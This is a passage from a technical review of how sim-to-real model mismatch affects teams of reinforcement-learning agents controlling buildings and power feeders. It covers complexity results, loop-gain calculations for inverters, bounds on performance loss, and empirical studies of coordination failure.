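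### The computational cost of separate information

Splitting information among several agents also makes it much harder to calculate the best policy. Over three steps, an agent with two possible readings and two possible actions can encounter 14 different sequences of readings. A policy must assign an action to each, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies. With a fourth step there are about a billion, and two such agents have about 10¹⁸ combinations of policies.

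A single agent can avoid much of this search by reducing its history to a probability for each possible state. In a team this is not enough, because each agent's best action also depends on what the others have measured and how they will respond. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved how much harder this makes the problem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000. In their proof, two agents each see one square of a large grid and must choose a tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if their tiles could belong to the same valid pattern. Since neither knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of success only if they agree in advance on a valid pattern for the entire grid. Finding such a pattern was already known to be extremely hard.

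*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) extends the analysis to agents that can communicate. The table uses three standard classes of difficulty. Computers can solve problems in P in polynomial time, which grows as a power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory instead of time, and its hardest problems probably take much longer. No algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NEXP in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take time that grows doubly exponentially, as the policy count above does.

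| What the observations reveal | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own observation gives the full state | P | P |
| Only the combined observations give the full state | NEXP | P |
| Even the combined observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP | PSPACE |

Free communication means that every agent can send its entire observation at every step without penalty. The team then faces the same problem as a single agent with all the sensors.

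Finding a good policy from partial observations can be hard even when an approximate answer would do. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, for a single agent without memory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy even as good as the average one unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

All these results concern the worst case, so a particular feeder or building may be easy. They also assume that the planner has an exact model, so they don't show how much a team loses to model mismatch. In practice, they mean that engineers generally can't tell how far a trained team falls short of the best possible one, even in the simulator. This makes it harder to separate the effects of mismatch from those of imperfect training.

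### Slow and well-measured systems

Partial observability may matter little in buildings, because they change slowly and have many sensors. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) offers some theoretical support for this. It shows that planning becomes far more manageable when agents share enough information and their observations reveal enough about the state. A short memory can then be enough, although finding the best policy for a team requires further conditions. The result concerns how much computation and data are needed, and it does not cover agents that share nothing once in service.

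An agent controlling room temperature can usually correct a mistake before anyone becomes uncomfortable, because its sensor measures the quantity that matters and heat from neighbouring rooms arrives slowly through the walls. This is harder with underfloor heating. The floor stores heat that a room sensor does not measure, so a room can go on warming for hours after the agent turns the heating down.

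The objection fails for airflow in a shared duct. A neighbour's damper can change the flow within seconds, while an agent that acts every few minutes sees only the combined effect of all the dampers. A local control loop that holds the duct's pressure constant would reduce the problem if the fan has spare capacity. The filter clogs slowly, over weeks or months, but this doesn't help an agent that doesn't measure the clogging.

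On feeders, whether local measurements are enough depends on the layout. *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks* (2013) gives conditions under which inverters that use only local information are certain to hold the required voltages, and conditions under which they cannot. An inverter can often regulate its own bus from its own measurements, but those measurements may not reveal a problem at another bus. In the Danish test, the load and the battery's output were steady during the overvoltage. The solar inverters had minutes to respond, but waiting gave them no new information about the battery's voltage.

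## Coupling between agents: when errors die out and when they grow

In the Danish test, the solar inverters did not help the battery, and its overvoltage persisted but did not keep growing. The cascade claim describes a worse failure, in which each agent's response to an error gives the next agent a larger one. This requires coupling, because without it an agent's mistake would affect only its own room or bus. Even with coupling, an error can weaken as it passes from agent to agent.

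### The argument in five steps

For a small mismatch to become a failure of the whole team, five things have to happen:

1. The mismatch changes the effect of one agent's action, or what the agent measures.
2. Coupling carries the resulting deviation to other agents.
3. Those agents cannot identify the cause, so they respond as they learned to in training.
4. Their responses change conditions for the first agent, and the deviation that returns is larger than the original.
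5. The deviation grows enough to do harm before a physical limit stops it.

The first three steps are common in teams that control a shared duct or feeder. A fault spread between rooms in a building trial covered in a later section. On the third step, He, Doshi and Banerjee (2024) point out that centrally trained policies perform well only if the other agents behave as assumed in training.

The fourth step depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a deviation is multiplied on each pass through the controllers and the equipment. If the loop gain is below 1 in magnitude, the deviation dies out, and if it is above 1, the deviation grows. The first three steps do not determine which happens.

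### Where the claim comes from

Qu and colleagues state the claim in their introduction and cite two earlier works for it. Both works are about making planning or learning manageable for larger teams, not about measuring how an error spreads.

In the first, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Cooperation with Auctioned POMDPs*, Capitan, Spaan and colleagues (2012) had several real robots track a moving target together. (A POMDP is the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP.) The severe mismatch they describe is between the communication that planning models assume and the communication that robots actually have.

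Capitán, Spaan and colleagues (2011) explain the method in a workshop paper with the same title. Each robot keeps its own estimate of the target's position and uses it to calculate the reward it could expect from each of several behaviours. It exchanges these figures with its neighbours, then independently calculates which robot should take which behaviour. If the robots' estimates differ, two robots can arrive at different assignments and choose the same behaviour.

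For example, suppose the best allocation gives robot A the first behaviour and robot B the second, for a total reward of 10.0, while the reverse allocation would give 9.9. An error of 0.2 in one of B's figures could make B prefer the reverse, and both robots would then take the first behaviour. This small mismatch causes a coordination failure because the two plans are nearly tied, not because of feedback. The robots hold a new auction at the next step, and Capitán and colleagues expect such clashes only occasionally.

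In a 2014 summary with the same title, Capitan, Spaan and colleagues come closer to the wording of the claim, noting that when a planner solves one model for a whole team, any small change in one agent means recalculating every agent's policy. This describes the computation needed for planning and doesn't show how badly the old policies would perform. Their simulations also suggest that tight coupling between plans is sometimes unnecessary. For two drones monitoring three areas for contamination, a joint policy took 14 hours to compute. Separate policies for the three areas took five minutes each, and when the drones divided them up by auction, the results over 1,000 runs were very similar to those of the joint policy. The simulations didn't test either approach with an inaccurate model.

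The second work that Qu and colleagues cite is *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability*, by He, Doshi and Banerjee (2022). The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the researchers track only how many agents take each action, not which ones. With 100 agents and three actions, there are 5,151 possible combinations of counts instead of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions.

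He and colleagues also show that their method predicts the other agents' actions more accurately as the team grows. If anything, this is evidence against a cascade, because independent errors partly cancel in a large group. A wrong reactance value would not cancel this way, since it can bias every inverter's correction in the same direction.

An earlier preprint, *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021), calculates the loss from misrepresenting coupling. In its example, four workers in an organisation choose between serving themselves, serving the group and balancing the two. A planner that treats the shared reward as a sum of separate interactions between pairs finds plans worth 12, while the best plan, which takes account of all four workers at once, is worth 13. The pairwise model therefore reduces the team's reward by about 8%, and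 the loss does not grow.

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, make the stronger claim that vulnerability to model mismatch is "magnified exponentially" when there are several agents. In their account, a disturbance makes one agent deviate, which changes the environment for the others. The other agents then adapt their policies, which changes the environment again for every agent, including the first. The account assumes that the returning deviation is larger than the original, but they give no loop gain. They also don't specify whether the growth is exponential in time, in the number of agents or in something else.

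This account fits agents that keep learning after deployment, the kind Farhat and colleagues study. Agents with fixed policies can still change their actions in response to one another, but they cannot adapt their policies, so only one of the two feedback routes remains. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) repeat the argument in milder terms in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, writing that even minor inaccuracies can destabilise a whole system. Both papers use the argument to motivate robust Markov games, a framework for training agents against a range of possible environments.

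A direct test of whether using a team increases performance loss would expose a single controller and a team to the same mismatch and compare their losses. The main experiments of Qu and colleagues instead use altered simulators to compare ways of training teams. They can show that one training method leads to smaller losses than another, but not that using a team increases the loss.

### Five inverters on one feeder

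To see what the fourth step requires, suppose five inverters each measure their own voltage once per time step and set their reactive power in proportion to the deviation they measured. Each new setting replaces the last. A brief surge in solar output raises all five voltages by 1%. The inverters respond one time step late, after the surge has ended, so their corrections create a new deviation in the opposite direction.

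Each inverter's correction moves its own voltage by 0.5 times the deviation it measured and moves each of the other four voltages by 0.1 times that deviation. At every step, then:

new deviation at one inverter = −(0.5 × its own last deviation + 0.1 × the sum of the other four)

When all five voltages deviate by the same amount, each step multiplies the deviation by −(0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = −0.9. The deviation goes from +1% to −0.9%, then to +0.81%, and is about 0.35% after ten steps. If the surge had lasted, each step would have multiplied the voltages' distance from their final level by the same factor.

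Now suppose the simulator is correct except that it sets the effect between inverters to 0.10, when it is 0.13 on the real feeder. The factor becomes −(0.5 + 4 × 0.13) = −1.02, so the oscillation grows, though slowly at first. A deviation of 1% takes 35 steps to double and 82 steps to exceed 5%. The table compares this case with one in which the inverters respond more gently.

| Effect on own voltage | Effect on each other voltage | Factor per step | Size of a shared 1% deviation after ten steps |
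|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 (simulator) | −0.90 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 (real feeder) | −1.02 | 1.22% |
| 0.2 | 0.020 (simulator) | −0.28 | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 0.026 (real feeder) | −0.304 | Less than 0.001% |

In both cases, the simulator's error in the effect of one inverter on another is 30%. This destabilises the first team, whose limit is an effect of 0.125, or an error of 25%. It makes no practical difference to the second team, which would become unstable only if the effect reached 0.2, ten times what the simulator assumed.

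The same calculation applies if every line on the feeder has 50% more reactance than the simulator assumed, which raises all the effects by half. The first team's factor goes from −0.9 to −1.35, and a deviation of 1% grows past 5% within six steps. The second team's factor goes from −0.28 to −0.42, and the corrections fade almost as quickly as they did in training.

Ordinary tests could miss the instability. With the other four switched off, any one of the inverters halves its deviation at every step, however strongly the inverters affect each other when running together. A short test of all five could also mislead. If a disturbance initially affects only one inverter on the unstable feeder, that inverter's deviation falls from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.32%, and by the fifth step to 0.23%. It then begins to grow, but takes about 80 steps to return to its original size. Any pattern of deviations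 combines a part common to all five voltages with differences between them. The differences shrink to 0.37 times their size at each step, which at first hides the growth of the common part.

Partial observability plays a smaller role here than the cascade claim suggests. A single controller that read all five voltages and applied the same rule would oscillate in the same way. It could diagnose the fault more easily because it would see all five voltages swinging together. But if such oscillations occurred in training, an agent with memory could also learn to notice its own voltage alternating between too high and too low at successive steps, and to respond less strongly.

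### What decides the loop gain

Training may push agents towards high gains. The first team reduces a lasting disturbance to 1/1.9, or 53%, of its original size, while the second team reduces it only to 1/1.28, or 78%. A reward for keeping voltage close to its target therefore favours the stronger response, and in an accurate simulator a factor of −0.9 does little harm. The reward gives the agents no reason to leave a margin for errors absent from the simulator.

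Whether a cascade develops also depends on how fast the agents respond, not only on how strongly. If each inverter moves only halfway from its present setting to the new one at each step, the shared factor on the unstable feeder becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.02 = −0.01 instead of −1.02, and the deviation disappears almost at once. The equilibrium voltages stay the same. A delay has the opposite effect, because an agent that acts on an old measurement may correct a deviation that has already reversed. A steady-state simulator leaves out oscillations that last seconds, but it can show voltages swinging from one three-minute step to the next.

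The inverters' limited capacity eventually stops the oscillation from growing. Suppose the inverters on the unstable feeder reach their full reactive power when the measured deviation is 3%. The oscillation then grows to about 3.06% and stays there. Customers' voltages remain within the 5% limits, but every inverter swings between full injection and full absorption at each step, which increases line losses. In this example, doubling the inverters' capacity would make the failure worse, because the voltage would swing by about 6.1%, outside the limits.

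Neural network policies complicate this analysis because their response is not proportional to the deviation. Near an operating point, the slope of the policy acts as the gain, and it may be gentle in the evening and steep at noon. A team can therefore be stable for most of the day but unstable for part of it.

### A limit on how much a team can lose

The inverter example tracks voltages. For reward, a standard result called the simulation lemma bounds how much the performance of any fixed set of policies can differ between a simulator and the real system.

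Let V be the expected total discounted reward on the real system and V̂ the same quantity in the simulator, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. P and P̂ are the corresponding transition probabilities. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between them, which means that for any state and joint action, the two never differ by more than ε on the probability of any set of next states. Then:

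V − V̂ = γP(V − V̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂

The first term on the right carries forward the difference that remains at the next step, and the second is the new error that the simulator adds at this step. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the second term is at most γε/(1 − γ). If D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state, it follows that D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and so

D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total reward is 100 and the bound is 9,900ε. If ε is 0.001, real performance is within 9.9 of simulated performance. The policies that perform best in the simulator can then fall short of the best real performance by at most 19.8, because the simulator can overestimate the chosen policies by 9.9 and underestimate the truly best ones by another 9.9.

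The formula contains neither the number of agents nor the coupling strength. It holds for one controller or 38, provided the policies are fixed. It also covers agents with memory and partial observations, as long as the state includes their memories and ε includes their observation errors.

The number of agents comes in when each one brings its own error. Suppose the next state has N parts, one per agent, which vary independently once the present state and the joint action are known, and the simulator has an error of ε in each part. The chance that at least one part comes out differently is at most the sum of the separate chances, Nε. The bound on the difference in performance becomes

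γNε / (1 − γ)²

This bound grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, not exponentially. With ε = 0.001 for each agent, it is 9.9 for one agent, about 59 for six and 99 for ten. With 11 agents it exceeds 100, which is more than any team could lose, so it is no longer informative.

For most physical mismatches, the bound is uninformative. Suppose the simulator gives a voltage of exactly 1.039 where the real feeder gives exactly 1.040. The difference hardly matters to customers, but the two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. If random demand spreads both voltages with a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance falls to about 0.04. The bound is then nearly 400, still four times the highest possible reward.

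The lemma therefore does not contradict the inverter example. It rules out a large loss only when the simulator's probabilities are nearly right. A 30% error in the effect between inverters can change those probabilities a great deal, and the lemma then allows any loss from none to total. The loop gain is needed to determine how large the loss is.

### Growth over time, with team size and in training data

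Three different kinds of growth are easy to confuse in the claim that mismatch is "magnified exponentially".

A deviation can grow exponentially over time. On the unstable feeder, it reaches 1.02ᵗ times its original size after t steps, until the inverters hit their limits. A single inverter with a factor of −1.02 on its own voltage would make the deviation grow at the same rate. In a team, the deviation can also spread from one agent to another, so the combined factor can exceed 1 in magnitude even when no agent's own factor does.

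Growth with team size is slower. If every inverter affects every other equally, the loop gain for N inverters is 0.5 + 0.1 × (N − 1), which rises by 0.1 with each new unit. Five inverters are stable with a gain of 0.9, but a sixth raises it to 1.0, where errors no longer die out, and a seventh raises it to 1.1, where they grow. A feeder can therefore become unstable when customers install more solar panels, even if the existing agents don't change.

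The amount of training data needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Farhat and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, agents learning on a live system build up a total regret of at least the order of √(K × M) over K episodes. Regret measures how far the agents' policies are from the robust equilibrium they are trying to learn, and M is the number of joint actions. For six inverters with ten settings each, M is a million. Ignoring constants, the average regret per episode is then at least 1,000/√K, so the agents need about a million episodes to bring it down to 1. Each additional inverter multiplies that number by ten.

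This describes how long learning takes, not how much a trained team loses when its simulator is wrong. The dependence on the number of agents also need not be exponential. Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on a measure of the learning problem's complexity, which may be much smaller than the number of joint actions, and does not depend explicitly on that number.

A second result from Farhat and colleagues bears more directly on mismatch. If the worst-case environment contains states that never occur in the training environment, then in the worst case every algorithm incurs a loss in every episode, because the agents never get the data they need. The lower bound on that loss stops rising with team size once there are more joint actions than steps in an episode, and then depends only on the number of steps.

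### When distant agents hardly matter

On a long feeder or in a large building, most agents are far apart, and an error at one end may have little effect at the other. *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Decentralized Inverter-based Voltage Control* (Xu, Zheng and Qu, 2023) uses a formal version of this idea, the exponential-decay property. It applies to networks in which each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its immediate neighbours.

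In such a network, a change more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach an agent. Until then the agent's rewards are unaffected. If its reward per step lies between 0 and r, the rewards after that point are worth at most

r × γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)

so the distant change cannot alter the agent's total expected reward by more than this. The limit shrinks exponentially with distance.

The limit on how much a distant change can affect an agent shrinks faster with distance when the discount factor is lower. With γ = 0.9, a change 32 links away, the greatest distance possible on a 33-bus feeder, can alter an agent's total discounted reward by at most 3% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the figure is 72%. The true effect is probably much smaller in both cases, because the proof relies only on travel time and discounting and leaves out the physical weakening of a disturbance along the line.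 For the same reason, the limit would hold even on a network where oscillations grew, so it does not show that the team is stable.

Xu and colleagues use the property to simplify training by giving each agent's critic information only about nearby agents. In simulations, agents whose critics received information only about immediate neighbours earned about as much reward as agents with fully informed critics when there were 6 or 54 inverters, and more when there were 84 or 114. With 114 inverters, this cut the critic's input from 1,140 numbers to an average of 54. Adding the next ring of neighbours improved the results further, but a third ring made them worse.

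These results are weak evidence that distant agents matter little, because a critic with fewer inputs is also easier to train. The agents ran in the same simulator they were trained in, so the tests do not measure how far the effects of a mismatch between the simulator and the real system would spread.

The property fails, or becomes useless, when distant agents affect one another without acting through the agents between them. Heat moving through walls fits the assumption well because it has to cross each room in turn. Air in a shared duct does not fit, because opening one damper changes the flow to every other zone, which makes all zones immediate neighbours. A shared boiler has the same effect if it cannot meet the whole building's demand. A shared reward can also link distant agents. If the electricity bill includes a charge for the building's highest demand of the month, each agent's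 best action depends on how much power all the others are using.

On feeders, whether the coupling between agents can be treated as local depends on the time scale. Xu and colleagues model the fast electrical changes in each line and let the agents act every 0.025 seconds. They argue that a change at one inverter reaches a distant one only through several intermediate quantities, so a simulator with small enough time steps can treat the interaction as local. In the steady-state simulator that Wang and colleagues used, a change at one bus alters the voltage at every other bus within the same three-minute step.

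Team size can still have a limited effect if the agents' physical influence on each other weakens with distance. Suppose an inverter's effect on the next one along a feeder is 0.1, and the effect halves with each further inverter. For an inverter in the middle of a very long feeder, the total is 0.5 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …) = 0.9. The loop gain never exceeds 0.9, however many inverters customers add at the ends.

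But if the true effects between inverters are 30% larger, the total for a very long feeder is 1.02. A short feeder with the same error remains stable because the inverters near its ends have fewer neighbours. The loop gain passes 1 at about 25 inverters, so a team of 20 would pass every test but could begin to oscillate after a few more houses were added to the feeder.

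## Coordination failure: what it is and what experiments show

On a feeder with too high a loop gain, each inverter would be stable by itself and only the group oscillates. This is one kind of coordination failure, which is a loss that arises because the agents' actions do not fit together, beyond the errors each would make alone. For a team of N agents facing a mismatch, a simple measure is

coordination loss = L_all − (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N)

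where L_all is the loss when the mismatch affects every agent, and L₁ is the loss when it affects only the first agent and everything else is as it was in the simulator. The result can be negative. Two agents that would each trip the same circuit breaker do no more harm together than either does alone.

### Three forms

Agents can take opposed actions. Suppose two adjoining rooms are both at 22 °C on a mild day and exchange heat only with each other. Each room's agent acts only when its sensor reads below 21 °C or above 23 °C. If the first room's sensor reads 1.5 °C too low and the second's reads 1.5 °C too high, the first agent heats its room while the second cools its own.

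If only the first sensor is wrong, its agent heats the room to 22.5 °C, the second room drifts up to the same temperature, and neither agent needs to do anything more. If only the second sensor is wrong, both rooms settle at 21.5 °C. But if both are wrong, the first agent holds its room at 22.5 °C and the second holds its room at 21.5 °C, so heat flows through the wall for as long as the sensors stay wrong. If the wall passes 100 watts per degree, the first room needs 100 watts of heating and the second needs 100 watts of cooling. Neither error alone would have required continued heating or cooling, so all 200 watts are coordination loss.

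However, agents can work against each other without a coordination failure. Suppose the same two agents each hold their own sensor reading at exactly 22 °C. One faulty sensor creates a difference of 1.5 °C between the rooms and wastes 300 watts of heating and cooling. Two faulty sensors create a difference of 3 °C and waste 600 watts. The agents oppose each other more strongly with two faults, but the loss is exactly the sum of the losses each fault would cause alone.

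Coordination can also fail because agents all do the same thing at the same time. Suppose ten home batteries each charge at 5 kW and the local transformer has 30 kW to spare. In the simulator, the batteries ran down at different times, so only a few ever charged together. After a real power cut, all ten are empty and start charging when the supply returns. Together they draw 50 kW and overload the transformer. Agents are more likely to act in unison if they share one policy network, because similar readings then produce similar actions.

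In the third form, an agent relies on a teammate that no longer behaves as it did in training. An office's agent may have learned to start heating late because the corridor's agent always warmed the corridor before dawn. If a technician replaces the corridor's agent with a thermostat that starts at eight, the office is cold in the morning, even though its own agent, sensor and radiator all work as they did in the simulator. Tessera and colleagues produced this kind of failure in their simulated game by replacing two of the four agents.

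### A test that would identify it

Identifying a coordination failure and its cause requires two comparisons under the same sim-to-real mismatch. In the first, researchers apply the mismatch to one agent at a time, then to all agents at once, and check whether the combined loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses. In the second, they compare control using local information with control using full information, and separate agents with one controller that runs all the equipment. The table gives illustrative figures for a building's monthly energy use, assuming equal comfort and equally thorough training.

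| Controllers | Energy use in the training simulator | Energy use with the mismatch | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller with every measurement | 88 | 92 | 4 |
| Separate agents, each with every measurement | 89 | 95 | 6 |
| Separate agents with local measurements | 91 | 103 | 12 |

A single, fully informed controller also loses 4 units, so that part of the team's 12-unit loss comes from general fragility rather than from using a team. Dividing the decisions among several agents adds 2 units, and restricting what each agent can measure adds another 6. A study that reported only the last row would show the total loss but not its causes.

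The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. The five inverters in the earlier example fail only as a group, but a single, fully informed controller using the same rule would fail too. The failure is therefore not caused by divided control or missing information, so communication links would help only if the agents used them to respond more gently.

In a simulator, these comparisons require only some extra training and a few extra runs. They are harder on physical equipment, where researchers cannot easily limit a mismatch to one agent. Researchers could still add a delay to one agent's commands and then to all agents' commands.

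### Small cars in a laboratory

The most direct physical evidence on teams of trained agents comes from traffic. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in a training simulator, a digital twin and a laboratory with real 1:18-scale cars, each 22 cm long. Each car has its own agent, which chooses a speed and a steering angle ten times a second. All the agents use copies of one policy network. The reward favours speed and staying near the centre of the lane, and penalises collisions and near-collisions.

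The researchers trained the cars in groups of four on a single simulated intersection, then tested them three at a time, without further training, on a larger map with an eight-lane intersection, a motorway loop and slip roads. They used three separately trained policies, three sets of starting positions and three repetitions of each combination, for 27 runs per environment. Each run lasted 18 seconds.

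| Average over 27 runs | Training simulator | Digital twin (second simulator) | Laboratory (physical cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Standard deviation of the collision rate | 1.33 | 2.80 | 6.26 |
| Distance driven outside the lane, per 100 m | 46.0 m | 38.8 m | 41.1 m |
| Distance from the centre of the lane | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

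Three cars together cover about 40 metres in a run, so these rates correspond to roughly 4 collisions across all runs in the simulator, 24 in the twin and 48 in the laboratory. Lane keeping, however, was worst in the training simulator, where the collision rate was lowest.

Timing errors by individual cars are a simpler explanation than poor coordination for why the cars hit each other more often while following their lanes about as well as before. Lane keeping measures a car's position across the road, but a collision at an intersection also depends on when the car arrives. The real cars have motor delays, and the overhead camera that locates them adds its own delay. A car that brakes a fraction of a second late can stay perfectly in its lane and still hit another car, even one that is following a fixed timetable.

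The control systems also differed. In the training simulator, the policy's commands act directly on the simulated car. In the twin and the laboratory, the policy plans a short path, and a separate model predictive control layer follows it. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the better lane keeping there to this layer, which smooths out abrupt commands. The nearly sixfold rise in collisions from the simulator to the twin occurred entirely in software and therefore reflects both the extra control layer and the more realistic model of the car.

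Comparing the twin with the laboratory gives a cleaner measure of sim-to-real degradation, because both use the same control layers. The collision rate roughly doubled in the laboratory, but results varied widely from run to run. If the 27 runs were independent, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, rose less, from 1.47 to 2.45. Manual resets may also have inflated the laboratory figure, because after each collision someone put the car back near its last valid position, which could have been close to another car.

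The researchers used three cars because preliminary tests with larger groups, such as five, led to frequent collisions and repeated manual intervention. More cars have more chances to collide, so this might not mean that coordination breaks down as a team grows. Going from three cars to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. Since the researchers divide collisions by the total distance that all the cars travel, the collision rate would double even if every pair behaved as before.

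Missing information probably contributed little to the collisions. The overhead camera gave the planning software every car's position, and the software used these positions to calculate what each agent observed. The collision rate still rose, which shows that a team can lose performance even when its agents have good information about one another. Beerwerth and colleagues plan to test onboard sensors and limited communication.

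The study has no single-agent comparison. The researchers could add one by putting a single car with a learned controller among cars that replay recorded journeys and measuring how often it hits them in each environment. If its collision rate rose as much from the twin to the laboratory as the rate in the study did, there would be no coordination loss to explain.

### 82,620 experiments in simulators

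In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested far more teams, but none on physical equipment. They trained 3,060 teams, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 variations in the training settings and five random starting points, and tested each team under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

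The tasks cover pairs of robot hands, swarms of small drones, road traffic and voltage control on distribution feeders. The voltage tasks use the test environment of Wang, Xu and colleagues. All four groups are simulated. Li and colleagues call them "real-world environments" because they model real robots or draw on data from real roads and grids. The disturbed tests ran in perturbed copies of the training simulators.

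The study applied 13 kinds of disturbance:

| What the researchers disturbed | How | Which agents | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, a simple attack or a learned attack | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, a simple attack or a learned attack | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| The environment | Changes to physical quantities such as mass, with the worst of 50 samples counted | The whole system | 1 |

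Eight of the 13 kinds of disturbance are attacks, in which the error is chosen to do the most harm. Random observation noise resembles ordinary sensor error, and the changes to physical quantities resemble wrong parameters. None of the 13 represents a delay, a lost message or an extra control layer.

For each kind of disturbance, the researchers measured robustness, the total reward a team earns while the disturbance lasts, and resilience, the total reward it earns afterwards, starting from the state in which the disturbance left it. These tests and one undisturbed test make up the 27 test conditions.

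Teams that scored well in the undisturbed simulator also tended to score well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Part of the link arises because robustness is measured as total reward, not as loss of reward, so a very small disturbance barely changes any team's score and the best teams still rank highest. The weakening is more informative because it means simulator scores are a reasonable guide for choosing among trained teams when engineers expect small mismatches, but a poor one when they expect large ones.

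Robustness to one kind of disturbance also failed to carry over to others. A team that coped well with disturbed actions might cope badly with disturbed observations or changed physics. Similarly, a team that coped with a small disturbance to every agent might not cope with a larger one to a single agent. Li and colleagues describe these abilities as uncorrelated, but their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that correlations are lower between categories than within them. The evidence for this is strong when the categories are observations, actions and environment (p < 0.001), and weaker when they are one agent and all agents (p < 0.05 for robustness).

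Teams trained with MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, which did better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG handles disturbed actions better because it keeps adding random noise to the agents' actions until training ends. Its agents have therefore already encountered errors of that type in their own actions and their teammates'.

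The study comes close to testing for coordination failure because it disturbs single agents and whole teams separately. But it uses a disturbance strength of 0.2 for one agent and 0.1 for all agents. With six inverters, one strong disturbance and six weak ones are too different to compare, and the main results are correlations, not sizes of loss. Repeating the tests at one strength, on each agent in turn and then on all of them together, would measure the coordination loss directly.

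Several of the findings suggest causes that have little to do with teams. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Changing the activation function, the formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input, consistently helped. The researchers attribute this to units that, with the usual formula, stay switched off in training and can switch on unexpectedly when the inputs change. A network that controlled a single room would have the same weakness.

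Parameter sharing is the only setting clearly connected to coordination. Agents that shared a neural network often did worse, both with and without disturbances. Li and colleagues point out that different locations on a feeder or road network can need different strategies, which a shared neural network is slow to learn. They also argue that a shared policy relies on teammates following the same policy, so it performs worse when a disturbance changes their behavior. This would be the third form of coordination failure, but the experiments do not separate it from the simpler problem of giving different inverters the same policy.

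### Changed outside conditions

Some changes come from outside the team, such as the weather, electricity prices and the tenants in a building. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in SMAX, a simulator of small battles modelled on the computer game StarCraft. A team of three to ten units fights opponents that follow a script. The team cannot choose the script, but the opponents react to how the team moves.

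Teams trained against the simulator's default opponents won almost every battle, but their win rates fell sharply when the researchers changed the script that controls the opponents. Training against several scripts did not solve the problem. The researchers combined 63 scripts with three starting distances to make 189 conditions, then trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of these and tested them on others. A test condition could differ from a training condition in only one way, such as which unit the opponents attack first. The table shows win rates averaged over five battle scenarios and the three training set sizes.

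| Training method | Conditions seen in training | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, a standard method | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| MAPPO with an added network that infers the current condition from past observations | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| MAPPO-style training against disturbed actions | 40.1% | 15.3% |
| LEICA, the researchers' own method | 78.2% | 59.5% |

The added network in the second row raised the win rate in new conditions by less than six percentage points. It should have closed most of the gap if the agents' only problem had been recognising which condition they were in, so partial observability does not seem to be the whole problem. LEICA also rewards agents for changes that influence what the opponents do next, such as moving to a position that draws them away. It did much better, but it still lost almost 19 points in new conditions.

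Training against disturbed actions did not protect against new opponents, and it also lowered the win rate in familiar conditions. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that robustness did not carry over between kinds of disturbance.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to a breakdown of coordination, in which patterns of joint action learned against the training opponents fail against others. This is plausible, but a single unit trained against one script might also lose to another, and the study does not test that. Battles are also a harsher test than building control. A cold front can take a heating system outside its training conditions, but unlike a scripted opponent, it does not respond to what the agents do.

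### RAND's simulated grid operators

In a popular account, the American research organisation RAND reports that its researchers ran "thousands of simulations of a working power grid" and that performance began to decline as more operators adopted AI. In the underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, describing their findings as suggestive and specific to one model. The paper has had no formal peer review.

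The model is a game between two types of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of groups of customers, choose how much to consume. Each operator's payoff is its own benefit or cost, minus a large penalty for any imbalance between total supply and total demand. All operators bear the same penalty. At each turn the program picks one operator at random, and that operator selects a new level of power. The probability that it selects option a is proportional to

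exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the operator's payoff from that option and T controls how strongly it prefers better options. Bad choices are therefore rare but possible. The program also cuts some operators off from communication at random, and they then keep their previous choice.

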